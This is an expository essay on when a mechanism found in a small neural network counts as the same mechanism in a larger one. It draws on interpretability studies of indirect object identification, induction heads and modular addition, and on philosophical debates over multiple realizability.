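# When a mechanism found in a small neural network counts as present in a larger one

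## The question, and what a reader needs to know to follow it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the calculations inside it. Researchers look for *mechanisms*, the organised parts and operations that produce a given behaviour. The search is laborious and becomes more so as networks grow, so most of the detailed results concern small ones. According to *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), most attempts to directly trace the parts behind a behaviour stop at models of about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Researchers hope that what they learn from such models also holds for larger ones. To tell whether it does, they need an *identity criterion*, a rule for when mechanisms in two networks count as the same.

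Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran the model on 100,000 sentences of this pattern and found that it gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. They traced most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that copy information from one place in the text to another.

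Suppose that a much larger model also answers "Mary". What would it mean for it to do so the same way? We can't look for the same 26 heads, because the larger model has a different set of heads. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, while the largest model examined by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* has 40 layers of 40 heads. Labels don't help either. Three of the most important heads in GPT-2 small are called 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, after the layer and the head's number within it. The head's number is arbitrary, because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads and reordering them changes nothing. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, points out that the numbers may not even stay the same when the same model is retrained from a different *seed*, the random starting point of a training run. A claim about head 9.6 is therefore about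 one trained network, and any claim that carries over to another network has to be of some other kind.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. Leaving out a normalisation step, layer $\ell$ does the following to the stream $h$:

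$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_r \mathrm{head}_{\ell,r}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The sum runs over the attention heads. The last term is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block that transforms the vector at each position separately. After the final layer, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Since components only add to the stream, a researcher can ask what any one of them contributed.

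Attention heads are the only components here that move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights that sum to one to that position and the earlier ones. Researchers say the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. It extracts some information from those positions and adds the weighted mixture to the stream at the current one. A description of a head therefore has to include both where it attends and what it copies.

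A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as the presence of a curve in an image. A neuron often doesn't correspond to a single feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers more often treat a feature as a direction, a particular weighted combination of many activations.

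A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that is enough to produce the network's behaviour on one task. Olah and colleagues build circuits from features, whereas Wang and colleagues build them from attention heads. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" can each refer to different quantities in different papers. Two groups that report "the same circuit" may therefore mean different things.

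To find out what a component does, researchers change an activation and observe the effect. In *ablation*, they delete the component's contribution. The crudest way is to set its output to zero, which is misleading if later components rely on its usual average value. Wang and colleagues instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name occurs twice but preserves the information that a name is in that position. In *activation patching*, researchers run the network on one input and replace an activation with one recorded on another input. If the output shifts accordingly, the activation carried information that affects the output. *Path patching* refines this method by applying the replacement only along chosen routes through the network, which separates a head's direct effect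 on the output from its effect through other heads.

### How GPT-2 small finds Mary

Using these tools, Wang and colleagues found a circuit that identifies the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. Three groups of attention heads perform most of this computation.

- *Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before.
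- *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) carry that record to the end of the text, where they reduce the next group's attention to "John".
- *Name mover heads* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Four smaller groups complete the circuit. Previous token heads and induction heads, described below, give the model another way to detect the repetition. Negative name movers lower the model's preference for the right answer, possibly as a hedge. The backup name movers were a surprise. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%, because these heads took over.

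The mechanism in the small model is only partly known, so anyone who checks a larger model against it is using an approximate description. With every head outside the circuit ablated and the MLPs left intact, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. But a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap as large as 87% of the original preference.

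### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-studied case of a mechanism that seems to recur from model to model. When token A appears again in a text where token B followed it earlier, an induction head raises B's score as the next token. For example, if a novel has mentioned "Vernon Quill" once, the head makes "Quill" likely after the next "Vernon", even if the surname never occurred in training.

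In the simplest version, two heads in different layers work together. The earlier one, a previous token head, writes into each position information about the token just before it, so the position that holds B also carries the information "preceded by A". The later one, the induction head, attends from the current A to the position that carries this information and copies the B it finds there. The later head has to read what the earlier head wrote, which is why Olsson and colleagues found ordinary induction heads in models with two or more layers and never in models with one.

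Researchers understand this mechanism down to the weights in the smallest models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simplified transformer and task, training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and finds that only 3 of them account for the appearance of the induction head. Nobody has a comparable account for a model with billions of parameters.

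### The universality hypothesis

Under the *universality hypothesis*, different networks trained on similar data learn similar features and circuits, so such findings should carry over. The question goes back at least to *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), which trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. All four reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The paper then paired each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activations correlated best with its own. Some pairs in the first layer matched almost perfectly, while the worst had correlations of around 0.3, so the networks shared some features and not others. Groups of units also tended to span the same small subspace even where the individual units differed. Whether two of these networks had "learned the same thing" therefore depended on whether one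 compared units or subspaces, even though the networks were the same size.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues stated the stronger and better-known version of the hypothesis, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. It was the third of three claims they called speculative. They had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in several image classifiers with different designs, but they described this evidence as anecdotal. They also warned that correlation is a weak test, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would fire on many of the same images and still be different features.

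The answer greatly affects how researchers plan their work. If the hypothesis holds, they can build a catalogue of features and circuits and look for them in each new model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) predicts that this would greatly reduce the resources needed for analysis. If the hypothesis is mostly false, researchers must study each model afresh. Olah and colleagues thought that the field would then have to focus on a few important models and hope that they stopped changing every year, which they have not. The hypothesis could also be partly true, with some lessons transferring between models and others not.

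*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls the degree to which findings generalise to other models "a somewhat open question". The fullest recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), splits the universality hypothesis in two. Weak universality is the claim that networks converge on the same algorithms, perhaps with different internal representations. Strong universality is the claim that the representations converge as well. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the weak version and less for the strong one. They warn that if only the weak version holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to others.

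### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says a finding "holds at scale" may mean that the larger model behaves like the small one, that it contains the same mechanism, or that the same research method works on it. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Similar behaviour does not establish a similar mechanism, even within a single model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) split tasks into variants, traced a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. A circuit from one variant accounted for the model's behaviour on the other in fewer than half of the pairs. If one network can use different mechanisms for two versions of a task, two networks of very different sizes can too.

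The difference shows up on unusual inputs. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model that discards the repeated name should make mistakes when both names are repeated, so they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. An extra mention of John instead did not have this effect. A larger model with the same mechanism should have the same weakness, but one that only gives the same answers on ordinary sentences may have a different weakness or none.

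A method can also work on a larger model without finding the same mechanism. When Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, path patching again picked out a small set of heads that directly influence the output. But not all of those heads attended to the two names, which suggested something more complicated than name movers. Later work, including *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), followed the task across a family of models. A method's failure doesn't show that a mechanism is absent either, since the mechanism could be present in a network too big to trace. Whether tracing stays practical is a separate question, and according to *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), the type of attention a model uses is a better predictor of how widely its circuits spread than its size is.

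### Two questions about sameness

The claim that a larger model has the same mechanism as a small one raises two questions. The first is what makes two mechanisms the same. The second is what reason we have to expect the same mechanism before looking inside the larger model.

Induction heads show why it is hard to say what makes two mechanisms the same. Analysing weights becomes very difficult in large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by what it does on repeated sequences of random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the previous copy of the current token, and it raises that token's score. They also reported evidence that GPT-2 does this in a different way, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes along its position, and a later head shifts that position forward by one. Both versions meet the definition, but they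 perform different operations on different information, so it is unclear whether they are the same mechanism.

Whether two networks share a mechanism depends on the *grain*, or level of detail, at which the mechanism is described. No two independently trained networks would match if described weight by weight, while every network that gets the answer right would match if the mechanism were described only as "something that outputs the right name". A useful identity criterion has to set a grain between these extremes and justify the choice. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe that an explanation may stay stable at the level of the algorithm while the underlying components change, and they argue that the field still lacks a general logic for getting from experimental results to claims about mechanisms. Philosophers of mind have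 debated a closely related problem, multiple realizability, for decades.

Even if researchers agreed on a criterion for a match, they would still need to know when to expect one. Trott complains that they have no coherent set of principles for guessing which findings will generalise. Olsson and colleagues are among the few to have addressed this directly. They studied 34 models and ablated heads more than 50,000 times, but in their largest models, of up to 13 billion parameters, the evidence that induction heads drive learning from context was mainly correlational. They therefore appealed to continuity across model sizes. Every model with more than one layer showed the same abrupt improvement early in training and formed induction heads as it did so. They asked where the mechanism would change between small and large models, if it does, and why no measurement shows the change.

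The challenge is fair, though they called the inference a matter of judgement and raised the best objection themselves. Larger models have room for other combinations of heads, which could form at the same time and have a larger effect. A smooth curve also rules out only changes that the measurement would detect. Their test for induction heads cannot distinguish the two routes, so it would miss a gradual switch from one to the other as models grew.

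## Multiple realizability: one kind, different structures

The two versions of the induction head do the same job by different operations, which raises the question of whether they belong to one kind. Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1960s over a similar question, called *multiple realizability*, of whether different underlying structures can produce the same kind of state or process. Their standard example is pain, which humans and octopuses both seem to feel although their nervous systems differ greatly. A structure that produces the state is a *realizer* of it.

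### Pain in different bodies

In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Putnam argued against the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. A defender of that theory has to find a single physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and molluscs are all in when they feel pain, and that no physically possible creature without pain could be in. Putnam allowed that such a state might exist, since octopus and mammal eyes are almost identical in structure even though they evolved separately and from different kinds of cells. But the theory covers every psychological state, so a single exception, such as hunger having different physical bases in mammals and octopuses, would refute it. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such an exception exists.

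He proposed instead that pain is a *functional state*, defined by its causes and effects. He made this precise by describing organisms as probabilistic automata. Such an automaton has a set of states and a table that gives the probabilities of the possible next states and outputs for each state and combination of sensory inputs. The table doesn't specify what the states are made of, so an animal and a silicon machine could fit the same one.

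That gives a very permissive criterion of sameness. As Putnam himself noted, everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, report his most extreme example. If an observer counts nothing as a change of state, any object fits the table of a machine that stays in its only state. Finding a description that two systems share therefore proves nothing unless there are limits on which descriptions are allowed. Researchers who match networks to algorithms by causal abstraction face the same difficulty.

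In 1972, Block and Fodor gave three reasons to expect multiple realization. First, brains are flexible, so after an early injury a right-handed person may come to process language in the right hemisphere. Second, distantly related species often evolve similar behaviour through different physiology, and the same may be true of psychology. Third, for any link between psychology and physiology in an organism, engineers could probably build a machine that has the psychology without the physiology, although no such machine existed at the time.

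They also found that the automaton criterion is too strict in another way. If one person is most likely to say "damn" on stubbing a toe and another "darn", their tables differ, so by this criterion their pains are of different types. A difference in one state can also make other states differ. Suppose a machine cycles through states A, B and C, and a second machine differs only in its output in state C. The two C states are then different. Because B leads to C, the two B states lead to different states, so they differ too, and the same reasoning applies to A. If each automaton has a path from every state to every other, the two have either all their states in common or none.

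If an attention head's role included everything it feeds into, no head in a larger network could play the same role as a head in a small one, because the larger network always has something different downstream. A criterion based on roles therefore has to leave out some connections, and whoever proposes it has to say which.

### Why such kinds do not reduce to physical ones

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science other than physics. Take a law of economics or psychology, "situations of kind $S_1$ bring about situations of kind $S_2$". On the strict view of reduction that he attacked, physics must supply matching kinds $P_1$ and $P_2$, "bridge laws" that connect them to the originals, and a physical law that does the same work:

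$$S_1x \leftrightarrow P_1x, \qquad S_2x \leftrightarrow P_2x, \qquad P_1x \rightarrow P_2x$$

His example was Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. People have paid with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signed cheques. A physical description that covered every monetary exchange would be a long list of alternatives, so the bridge would have the form $S_1x \leftrightarrow Q_1x \lor Q_2x \lor \dots \lor Q_nx$, where each $Q$ is one physical way of paying.

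Fodor denied that a list of money's physical forms names a kind that physics can use. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and it is a law that friction causes heat. But it is not a further law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. If economists treated each physical form of money as a separate kind, they would have no generalisations left to state. On Fodor's view, a category counts as a kind because it supports generalisations, whatever its members are made of. Each exchange of money is still a physical event, and only the grouping is peculiar to economics.

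The account also explains why such generalisations have exceptions. A particular realizer may fail to produce the expected effect under some conditions, even though it still obeys the laws of physics. A generalisation about induction heads could fail in the same way. Two differently built heads might both complete a repeated name in ordinary text, while only one does so in a text with some unusual feature. A researcher could use the kind to predict what happens in general, but would need to know about the realizer to predict the exception.

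### Coarse functions and fine structures

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997, expanded into a journal article in 1999), Bechtel and Mundale argue that the evidence for multiple realization is largely an illusion, created by describing mental states coarsely and brains in fine detail. People count human and octopus hunger as one state by ignoring what each animal eats and how it looks for food, but count the two brains as different by attending to fine anatomical detail. If hunger and the brain are described at the same level of detail, the two animals either share both a mental state and a kind of brain activity, when the description is coarse, or differ in both, when it is fine.

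Bechtel and Mundale support this with examples of how neuroscientists work. Korbinian Brodmann, who published a map of 47 areas of the human brain in 1909, compared 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave corresponding areas the same numbers. Brain-imaging researchers average their data over many people, and would get no clear results if individual brains differed as much as philosophers suppose. They add that asking whether two things are the same makes little sense until someone says in what respect.

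It's easy to make this mistake with networks. Someone who describes the function in almost no detail ("gives the right name") and the structure in almost full detail (a list of 26 heads) will find a new realization in every model.

In one of several replies to this diagnosis, *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) consider an artificial network as the other realizer. To preserve a one-to-one match, one would have to count part of the network as the same "brain area" as part of a human brain. The term would then stand for a function, and brain areas themselves would be multiply realizable. They also reject the 1999 article's inference that the usefulness of neuroscience to psychology is evidence against multiple realization, because studying one realizer can be informative even if there are many others.

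The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro objected to the choice of evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*. The brain areas that neuroscientists compare across species are mostly homologous (inherited from a common ancestor), so their similarity is unsurprising. The informative cases would be different brains with similar abilities. The same concern applies to model families. If one developer trains several sizes of a model with the same design and data, agreement among them is weak evidence about a model that another developer built differently.

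Another difficulty is the lack of a common scale for grain. The blog post *What is “the grain problem”?* notes that psychological properties are easy to arrange from coarse to fine (vision, colour vision, trichromatic colour vision), but it is unclear what the matching scale would be for the biology. Likewise, there is no standard way to tell whether a three-step algorithm and a 26-head circuit are at the same grain. Bechtel and Mundale rightly warn against careless comparisons, but they don't show that careful ones would always yield a match.

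### Which differences count

Shapiro's own case against multiple realizability concerns relevance more than grain. In a 2000 article, he argued that two things are different realizations of a kind only if they differ in how they do their job. A steel waiter's corkscrew and an aluminium one differ physically, but not in any property that helps to remove a cork, so they are not different realizations of a corkscrew. Neither are two corkscrews that differ only in colour.

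He then posed a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, about two things that do the same job. If they share most of the properties that matter to the job, they are the same realization. If they share few, they may count as one kind in name, but the few other generalisations true of both would be "numbingly dull", such as the fact that all mousetraps can catch mice.

Colin Klein similarly argued in 2008 that "brittle" is a poor guide to which findings will carry over between materials, since discoveries about brittle steel seldom hold for brittle glass. The same problem matters for learning about large models from small ones, because two networks can both belong to the kind "does indirect object identification" even if no other finding about one is true of the other.

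Together with Thomas Polger, Shapiro turned the idea of relevance into explicit conditions, first in an article from 2012 and then in a book by Polger and Shapiro (2016). Two systems are different realizations of one kind only if they meet all four:

1. The science that studies the function puts both systems in the same kind.
2. The science that studies the structure puts them in different kinds.
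3. The structural differences are among the features that enable the systems to perform the shared function. In their phrase, the systems must be "differently the same".
4. The structural differences go beyond those that merely make one system perform the function differently from the other.

These conditions rule out some famous examples. Experimenters rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the animals could still see. But they saw worse than normal ferrets, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the rewired region had developed some of the anatomy of normal visual cortex. So the region did not perform quite the same function as normal visual cortex, and its structure was not entirely different. Other examples do meet the conditions, including the single-lens eyes of vertebrates and the compound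 eyes of insects. Polger and Shapiro accept that multiple realization happens and deny only that it is common enough in minds to rule out identifying mental processes with brain processes.

The two induction heads meet the first condition because both fit Olsson and colleagues' definition. They meet the third because they differ in how they find the right token. Checking the fourth would require measuring whether one version performs worse. Differences in how heads are numbered within a layer are irrelevant to multiple realizability, as are differences in colour between corkscrews.

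The second condition is harder to apply because it assumes a science with a settled list of structural kinds. Critics of the book, among them Mark Couch and Danny Booth, doubted that even neuroscience and psychology can always supply one. Interpretability researchers have no such list and don't agree on what a circuit is. For each difference they judge relevant, they would have to show that it affects how the network does the task.

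### Same output, different settings

Defenders of multiple realizability answered Shapiro's dilemma by looking at how wholes depend on their parts. Carl Gillett argued that Shapiro compares properties of a single object, such as a corkscrew's metal and its ability to pull corks. Scientists more often explain a property of a whole by different properties of its parts. Two wholes can then share exactly the same property even though their parts differ in ways that affect it. Ken Aizawa described how this happens through *compensatory differences*, in which a change in one part offsets a change in another. For example, the voltage across a resistor is the product of current and resistance, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the voltage unchanged.

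An example from neuroscience is the pyloric rhythm, a repeating three-part beat that a small group of neurons drives in the stomach muscles of lobsters and crabs. In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit with three model cells and the synapses between them. They varied the cells' electrical properties and the strengths of the synapses, and ran just over 20 million combinations. About a fifth produced a rhythm of roughly the right form. They then applied a stricter test based on recordings from real lobsters, which set limits on features such as cycle length and the timing of each cell's burst. About 450,000 combinations passed, or 2.2% of the total. Some of these produced almost indistinguishable rhythms despite very different synapses and cell properties.

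Whether the 450,000 circuits that passed the stricter test count as one mechanism or many depends on what is being explained. All of them came from the same wiring plan, so somebody who wants to know why the cells fire in turn can treat them as a single mechanism with different settings. They are not interchangeable for predicting what a drug will do, because a drug that weakens one synapse could stop the rhythm in a circuit that depends on it heavily and barely disturb another. Almost 98% of the combinations failed the stricter test, so the result doesn't mean that any combination will work.

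Biologists call it *degeneracy* when structurally different elements can do the same job, and Carrie Figdor has argued that it is frequent enough in the brain to make multiple realization a live empirical hypothesis. Degeneracy can also occur within a single network, as in GPT-2 small, where backup name movers take over when researchers ablate the usual ones. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that Polger and Shapiro's fourth condition would probably exclude many cases in which an organism maintains a function after damage, and that such cases reveal something important about how living things work. They also matter for anyone who wants to switch off a behaviour in a network, because ablating one realizer may leave another in place.

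### Levels and purposes

One common way to state a grain comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg et al., 2024) explains these levels using a cash register and applies them to claims about language models.

| Level | Question | Cash register | Claim about a language model |
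|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system do? | It adds | It can complete sentences grammatically |
| Algorithmic | By what steps, on what representations? | It adds decimal digits from the right and carries | It locates the subject, finds its number and picks a verb form to match |
| Implementational | Which physical parts carry out the steps? | Gears or silicon circuits | A particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number |

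A register that works in binary does the same computation as a decimal one by a different algorithm, and a mechanical register can follow the same algorithm as an electronic one. Small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, let researchers study such differences in detail. He and colleagues recommend that every study state which level it describes, which would prevent many misunderstandings. But each level allows coarser and finer descriptions. For example, "find the repeated name and discard it" and a full account of how each group of heads in GPT-2 small contributes can both count as algorithmic descriptions, and a larger model could match the first without matching the second.

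Carl Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds*, examined the view that real kinds exist independently of how people classify things, and that things form such a kind if the same type of mechanism explains why their properties occur together. Craver replied that people still have to decide which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and the next begins. These decisions depend partly on what people want to explain. He therefore doubted that appealing to mechanisms could settle disputes about kinds neutrally.

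The induction heads suggest that sameness can depend on a purpose without being arbitrary. Suppose the purpose is to predict whether a model will complete a surname that appeared earlier in the text. Both versions of the head do this, so they are the same for that purpose. Suppose instead that the purpose is to predict what happens when a researcher erases the information about preceding tokens that earlier heads write into the stream. The version that relies on this information should fail and the version that shifts a position should keep working, so they are different for this purpose. The researcher chooses the purpose, but the networks determine whether the two versions count as the same for it. David Lewis made a similar point about pain by comparing it to lottery numbers. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" don't contradict each other if they refer to different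 weeks.

Craver's worry still applies when a researcher picks the purpose after seeing the results, because they can always find one that makes two networks the same. A purpose as vague as "understanding the model" excludes almost nothing. So the researcher has to state the purpose before comparing the networks, and it has to be specific enough to imply predictions. Purposes can also conflict, and no fact about the networks determines which should take priority.

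### What philosophers say of deep networks

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take a similar position on artificial networks. They criticise the search for the one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one, and which level matters most depends largely on the researcher's goals. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A division that suits a researcher's purpose but predicts nothing would fail this standard.

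They also point out that the word "feature" is ambiguous. It can refer to the *vehicle*, the part or direction inside the network that represents something, or to the *content*, the property of the input that is represented. One network might represent curves with a single neuron and another with a direction across many neurons. Saying that "both networks have a curve feature" would then be true of the content but misleading about the vehicle.

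McGrath and Russin are more interested in what one realizer can teach us about the kind. They consider deep networks the most plausible artificial realizations so far of human abilities such as recognising speech, but leave a conclusive demonstration to later work. Their main argument is that multiple realizability implies that psychological kinds are not identical to physical kinds, but does not imply that psychologists can ignore the physical details. Philosophers often treat these two claims as one.

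They illustrate this with chess, which people can play with carved pieces, on a screen or with coconuts in the sand. Someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game may notice that all the pieces in the front row have the same shape, which suggests that they move alike. This clue is useful even though a game with coconuts may not offer it. Similarly, the wiring of a small network can suggest an algorithm that a larger network might carry out with different wiring, but showing that the larger network does so takes a separate test.

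The claim that two networks have the same mechanism is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a grain and which differences are relevant. A complete version might read: "Both models find the repeated name, reduce attention to it and copy the other one, and it doesn't matter how many heads they use or in which layers." The grain here is a three-step algorithm. This claim can be refuted. If a second mention of Mary misled the small model but not the large one, a defender of the claim would have to find a difference in the surrounding parts of the models that explained this, or give up the claim.

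## Small networks whose algorithms are known

Whether two mechanisms count as the same can depend on how much detail researchers use to describe them. Networks small enough for researchers to write down the whole mechanism show this most clearly. The usual example is a network trained on modular addition. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 is 2, because counting starts again at 0 after 6. Researchers can run such a network on every possible input and inspect every weight, so their disagreements about what it does don't come from missing data.

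### Adding with waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network memorised those pairs early and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the network adds.

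It places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. For a modulus $p$, the number $a$ gets the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The whole number $k$ is a frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ wind around the circle. The network's embedding, the vector it assigns to each input number, stores the cosine and sine of this angle. Call the angles of the two inputs $u$ and $v$. The attention and MLP layers combine them according to a school identity (a matching one gives the sine):

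$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u\,\cos v - \sin u\,\sin v$$

Finally, the network gives every candidate answer $c$ a score, with a weight $\alpha_k$ for each frequency:

$$\mathrm{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so all the waves peak together at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

To compute 5 + 4 modulo 7 with $k=1$, each number is placed 51.4° further round a circle than the last, so 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The two angles add up to 462.9°, or 102.9° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. The scores below give both frequencies a weight of 1.

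| Candidate answer | Score with $k=1$ | Score with $k=2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Adding a second wave increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The trained network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies. A weighted sum of those five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores. Removing them reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

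### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this procedure the clock and reported a second one, the pizza, in networks that add modulo 59. Both begin with numbers on a circle. A clock adds the two angles, whereas a pizza averages the two vectors, which gives the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to, and the regions around these lines look like slices. For a single frequency, the scores are:

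$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2, and a clock gives the two sums identical scores. With $k=1$, a pizza multiplies the scores for 5 + 4 by 0.90 but those for 6 + 3 by only 0.22, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is near the centre. A pizza needs other frequencies to handle such pairs. With $k=2$, the numbers are in a different order around the circle, and the factor for 6 + 3 rises to 0.90.

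The procedures also need different operations. A clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, which attention makes possible. A pizza only needs absolute values, which an MLP can easily build from ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero.

Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the networks apart. If a network uses the pizza algorithm, its scores should respond in the same way to a small change in either input's vector, which is not generally true of the clock algorithm. This symmetry was 0.99 in a network with constant attention and 0.33 in one with ordinary attention, where 1 is perfect symmetry. They also measured how the right answer's score depends on $a-b$, on a scale from 0 (it depends only on $a-b$) to 1 (it does not depend on $a-b$). The result was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with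 ordinary attention. In the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in scores and the clock formula about 75%.

To test what determines whether a network learns the clock or the pizza algorithm, they varied an "attention rate" from 0, where every head weights all positions equally, to 1, which is ordinary attention. Networks tended to learn pizzas at low rates and clocks at high rates, with a sharp changeover between them. The changeover came at a higher rate in wider networks, which they attributed to extra width strengthening the MLP more than it strengthens attention. This matters for inferences from small models to large ones, because widening a network near the changeover can change the algorithm it learns even when the task, data and accuracy stay the same.

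Many of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had cleanly circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study.

### One abstract algorithm

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. They compared this to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a graph. It is the same algorithm whether programmers write it with a queue or a linked list, even though the compiled code differs.

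Their candidate is an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Only 10 satisfies both conditions, and since 91 is 7 × 13, the theorem guarantees that there is always exactly one such number. All the numbers that leave the same remainder form a *coset*. A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful factors, so McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset, a run of numbers that are neighbours on the circle for a given frequency. The abstract algorithm has three steps:

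1. Pick a number of random frequencies that grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.
2. For each frequency, build neurons that respond when the answer lies in a particular approximate coset.
3. Add up the responses, so that the number that fits all of them gets the highest score.

The evidence covers MLPs, clocks and pizzas with one to four layers. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input was close to the sum of one wave in $a$ and one in $b$ with the same frequency. Replacing neurons with fitted waves preserved the networks' accuracy over a wide range of training settings. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as the researchers expected from a theorem in the paper. The theorem implies that four random frequencies modulo 113, or eight modulo 11,300, are enough to give at least an even chance that the right answer beats every other by more than a tenth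 of the maximum score. When the modulus was 66, which has factors, every architecture favoured frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

The unification has gaps. In the later layers of transformers, many neurons also carried waves in $a+b$, which the MLPs did not need. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every available frequency instead of a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or an embedding changes this.

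Several of the same researchers then argued that the networks are also alike in finer detail. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped the neurons that share a frequency and examined the shape their joint inputs trace out over all sums. In the first MLP layer, networks with ordinary attention, including a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, produced the same flat disc as pizza networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally in practice.

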